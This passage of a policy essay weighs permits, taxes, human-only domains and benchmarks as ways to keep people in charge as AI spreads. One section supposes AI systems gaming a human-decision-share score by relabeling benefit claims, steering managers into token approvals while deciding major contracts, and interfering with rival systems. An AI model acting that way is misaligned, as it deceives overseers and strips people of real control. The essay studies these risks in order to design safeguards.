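| Taxes | The tax authority | AI companies or employers, and their customers | Stops uses worth less than the tax | Build AI in-house or hide it in another product |
| Human-only domains | Inspectors or professional bodies | The public, through higher costs and delays | Blocks every use in the domain | Have a person approve what AI has already settled |

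An equal quota would require every firm to keep the same human decision share. Canada has set a similar quota for radio, requiring 35% of the popular music each station plays to be Canadian. Some stations saved many of those songs for hours when few people were listening, so the regulator also applied the quota to weekdays. A bank could similarly meet its quota by assigning its loan officers the smallest loans.

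Quotas also waste money because they don't depend on how much each firm gains from AI. Suppose a warehouse and a clinic each make 1,000 decisions a day, and the law lets them automate 1,000 between them. Automating a decision saves the warehouse $9 and the clinic $1. With equal quotas, each automates 500, and together they save $5,000 a day. If they can trade permits, the warehouse buys the clinic's 500 and automates all its decisions. The total saving rises to $9,000 a day, and humans still make 50% of the decisions across the two firms.

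If automation saved the clinic more money instead, the clinic would buy the permits. Software would make every decision about patients while people decided where to stack boxes, and the human share would still be 50%. Permits move automation to wherever it is most profitable, which may be where people most need a say. Unlike tons in the sulfur dioxide market, decisions cannot be treated as interchangeable.

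Separate floors for each sector would prevent that trade while still letting firms exchange permits within a sector. Moon and Boudreaux's proposed minimums for high-stakes domains are such floors. A rough precedent is a 2024 US Federal Railroad Administration rule that required at least two crew members on most trains. Inspectors can easily count the people in a cab, but they can't tell from the count what the crew decides.

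The most detailed permit proposals limit computing power rather than decisions. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) recommends tradable allowances for the computation that companies use to run AI for consumers. It aims to improve efficiency and doesn't cap the training of new models. Plan A, a set of recommendations in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would have a group of countries cap robots as well as computing power. According to passages quoted in the forum post *plan a by ai 2040*, the United States would be limited to 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one robot would cost about $200,000. A factory would save that amount for each robot it hid from inspectors.

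Chips are easier to count than decisions, but a count could miss some. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that a large rise in consumer hardware production could undermine the cap. Plan A suggests requiring permits for consumer chips too, or redesigning them so that nobody can use them to train AI.

A cap on computing also does not control how the computing is used, since the same chip can be used to translate a menu or to refuse someone parole. In Plan A's scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, money from the permits pays for a citizens' dividend, but only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Such permits could slow the change and compensate people for it without keeping them in charge. The AI policy researcher Séb Krier objects that the caps would create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning income that exists only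 because the state restricts supply. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the plan sets up a global central planner. Governments would still control a large income that did not depend on their citizens' work.

### Taxes on AI

With a tax, the government doesn't have to prove which firm caused the fall. Each firm pays tax on its own use or sales of AI, and the government raises the rate if the national figure keeps dropping. But nobody knows in advance how much automation a given rate will prevent. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a fixed quantity is better than a tax when harm rises steeply beyond some point, as the gradual disempowerment argument predicts it will. A tax is still easier to introduce while nobody knows where that point is.

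The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in August 2026, would tax large AI companies at a rate that rises with a society-wide measure, unemployment. According to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell (the small pieces of text that models read and write) or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. The money would pay for new public jobs.

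A firm that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would owe the tax itself, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A new lender that had never employed loan officers could argue that it had not reduced any such costs. A company that built AI only for its own use would have no token sales or AI revenue to tax.

The choice of unit also matters. Another bill, proposed by Senator Mark Kelly in September, would use what Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) calls tech taxes to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. The tax commentator Leahey (2026) points out that the bill prices "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. A ten-megabyte video would then count as a thousand units and a letter refusing someone a mortgage as one. A tax on data centers' energy, among the ideas in Roll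 Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), would rely on meter readings that are hard to fake, but it would charge the same for energy used to forecast the weather as for energy used to screen job applicants.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many alternatives, including a higher tax on corporate profits. That tax would currently collect nothing from the leading AI developers because they do not make a profit. It also would not reduce automation in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, since the choice that maximizes a firm's profit also maximizes the 80% it keeps after tax. The list also includes taxes on layoffs and a surcharge for displaced workers, both paid by employers. These address displacement more directly, but a firm could avoid a layoff tax by not replacing people who leave.

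*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) would base the tax rate on which tasks machines take over from people and which new tasks people gain. This comes closest to taxing displacement itself, though someone would have to classify the tasks. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on corporate equity. The index would not require tracing any job loss to a particular firm.

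In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect multinational companies to shift income to tax havens unless countries cooperate, and note that the owners of AI software could manipulate its price. They also expect hardware to become the scarce input eventually. Software's share of income would then fall toward zero, so a token tax would matter less and less, while a tax on chips and robots should remain effective for longer.

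How the government spends the money also affects human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using some of it to subsidize human participation in key sectors. Cash payments alone would leave people dependent on the state, and Epoch AI's *controlling the capital after agi* sets out an argument that this dependence is a fragile equilibrium.

### Decisions reserved for people

A government could instead forbid AI from making certain decisions. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House proposed banning federal funding for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Since August 2025 Illinois has barred AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may still use AI for administrative work.

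These rules avoid the attribution problem because a single violation is enough to break them. But they forbid good uses along with bad ones. In Illinois, that could mean longer waits for patients who cannot find a therapist. The Illinois law also exempts self-help materials, so a company might describe its chatbot as self-help.

Nuclear launch is the clearest case for accepting the drawbacks of a ban, because one mistake could kill millions of people. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false. An officer who saw only an AI's summary of the evidence would have found it much harder to recognize the false alarm. A ban therefore has to protect people's access to the evidence and their time to consider it, as well as their control over the launch.

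*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) would extend the idea to high-impact government decisions in general. Sahoo argues that a slower process is worthwhile because people lose the ability to deliberate if they stop doing it, but does not claim that they would decide better than AI.

### Making AI systems carry the limit

A government might try to avoid dividing the limit among firms by having each AI system protect the indicator itself. The system's score would include an impact penalty:

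score = r − β · (H₀ − H₁)

H₀ is the national human decision share if the system does nothing, and H₁ is the share if it acts. As before, r is the reward for the task and β is the weight of the penalty. This penalty has the same weakness as the test applied to the hiring programs. It measures the effect of each firm's system on the assumption that the other 9,999 keep running, so the penalty is only 0.001β, or zero if a rival would have automated the same decisions.

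Nobody could check the system's prediction against the national figure either, because measuring a share near 80% to within 0.001 percentage points would take a random sample of about six billion decisions. If the designers raised β until 0.001 points mattered, they would stop all 10,000 systems, although the country had room for 5,000.

Penalizing every system for the full 10 points would not help, because each system's choice would still change the total by only 0.001 points. Each system would also gain a reason to interfere with others, as the agent in the sushi restaurant did.

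The calculation gets harder when effects interact. Suppose a bank could automate its loan decisions and a separate firm could automate the appeals. If only the bank automates, human influence falls by 2 points, because people can still appeal to a person. If only the appeals firm automates, it falls by 1 point. If both automate, no person looks at any case, and human influence falls by 9 points.

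| | Bank | Appeals firm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if it automates first | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Extra loss if it automates second | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Suppose two firms together cause a loss of 9 points, but the losses they would each cause alone add up to only 3. Assigning each firm the loss it would cause alone leaves 6 points unassigned, while assigning each the loss it adds to the other's gives a total of 15. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages a participant's effect over every order in which the participants could have joined, and the resulting shares always add up to the total loss. It also assigns shares when either firm's departure would change nothing. For example, if either of two vendors would cause a loss of 6 points alone, and both together also cause 6, each can say that its rival would have done the same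 without it, but the Shapley value still assigns them 3 points each.

The method has serious problems as a rule for thousands of firms. An exact calculation needs the outcome for every possible combination of participants: about a thousand combinations for 10 firms, more than a billion for 30, and a number with 3,011 digits for 10,000. Sampling some of the orders in which participants could join makes the arithmetic manageable, but someone still has to estimate the outcomes for combinations that never occurred.

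Firms could also manipulate their shares. Suppose a loss of 6 points happens only if both a bank and an appeals firm automate, so each is assigned 3. If the bank sets up two subsidiaries, and automation by either one together with the appeals firm is enough to cause the loss, each subsidiary is assigned 1 point and the appeals firm 4. The bank's total falls from 3 points to 2, though nothing has changed for its customers.

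Even a perfect division would not make the indicator a safe goal for an AI system. Suppose a system that handles 1,000 benefit claims earns a higher score when the human decision share rises. A proper human review of every claim would cost $20,000. Having a clerk click "approve" on each would cost $100, and relabeling the claims as "routine updates" would cost nothing. If all three raised the share equally, a system that maximized its score as cheaply as possible would relabel the claims, even if it had no wish to deceive.

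The system could also steer people into token roles. An office assistant might ask a manager to approve fifty choices of font and wording, then pick the supplier for a major contract without asking. The manager would have made 50 of 51 decisions, or 98%. The assistant might also discourage people from delegating chores they would gladly give up. It would be safer to leave the indicator out of the system's objective and have outside auditors use it. Firms would still favor systems that score well, but systems would not be trained to raise their scores.

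### Testing each assistant instead

Developers could also test for behavior that supports people's control over their own lives, without tracing its effect on a country. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models this way in *HumanAgencyBench*. They used one AI model to write and select 500 user messages for each of six behaviors and another to grade the answers. Each answer started with 10 points and lost points for each fault.

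| Behavior | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects the user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement in the message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
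| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as a partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall and did best at deferring important decisions, scoring 59.5% to xAI's 17.8%, but they did worst at avoiding value manipulation. Newer models were not reliably better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

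Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people grade a sample of the answers. The AI grader agreed with the average human score more closely than individual people agreed with one another. This supports using the AI grader, but it also shows how much people disagree about what respecting someone's agency requires. A user who knowingly asks an assistant to make a decision might resent a refusal.

Such tests make responsibility clear, because a developer cannot blame other firms for its own model's answers. But each test covers a single reply to an invented message in English, whereas dependence builds up over months. The scores also do not add up to a national figure. An assistant could earn full marks while the same model, running inside a bank's software, refused thousands of loan applications that no person reviewed. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets.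 A regulator could use the scores to spot a sudden change, like the one between Claude 3.5 and Claude 4, and then ask the developer to explain it.

### Competition, borders and stopgaps

All these methods give up some of the benefits of AI, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the greater the lost benefits, the stronger the incentive to get around the limit. Suppose an illegal use of AI saves a firm $1 million a year, and inspectors catch one offender in ten. The fine has to exceed $10 million to make cheating unprofitable. If better AI triples the saving, the fine has to triple too, or inspectors have to catch three times as many offenders. A limit that worked when the law took effect would weaken as AI improved, unless enforcement kept up.

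Firms can also meet the limit by moving decisions abroad. Suppose a country's firms make 100 decisions about its residents, and the law requires people to make 60% of the decisions made inside the country. The firms send 40 decisions to AI systems elsewhere. People make 36 of the remaining 60, which is exactly 60%, so the firms comply even though people now make only 36% of all the decisions about residents.

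The country could close this gap by counting decisions according to where the affected person lives. It would need records from foreign companies, which it could require as a condition of selling in the country. Taxes are easier to adapt. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales, so that moving computers abroad would not reduce what they owe. Neither approach helps a firm that has to compete in other countries against fully automated rivals. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence.

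For these reasons, they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones on the way to something more robust. Sahoo's simulation suggests something similar. In it, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years if people have ways to contest decisions and high-impact problems are guaranteed attention. These figures come from the model's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real timing. Sahoo presents them as a reason to think such safeguards are insufficient.

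But an extra decade would be valuable if governments used it, for example to build the statistics they lack and run drills while staff still remember how to work without AI. A stopgap is also more useful early on, because keeping a skilled workforce is much easier than rebuilding one. The risk is that a government treats the delay as a solution while companies use the time to lobby against the limit.

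International agreement would reduce the cost of a limit and firms' incentive to move abroad. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually did. A few factories make most advanced AI chips, so a similar trade rule could work for computing power. But industry found good substitutes for most of the chemicals, whereas a country that gives up automation may have nothing equally profitable to replace it with.

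*plan a by ai 2040* expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of Plan A to negotiate, because countries have no obvious split to settle on. Governments would also have to agree that there is a danger. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* points out that someone who does not believe in superintelligence has no reason to want a deal with China. An agreement would probably have to start with things foreign inspectors can count, such as chips and robots, because no government could yet verify another country's human decision share.
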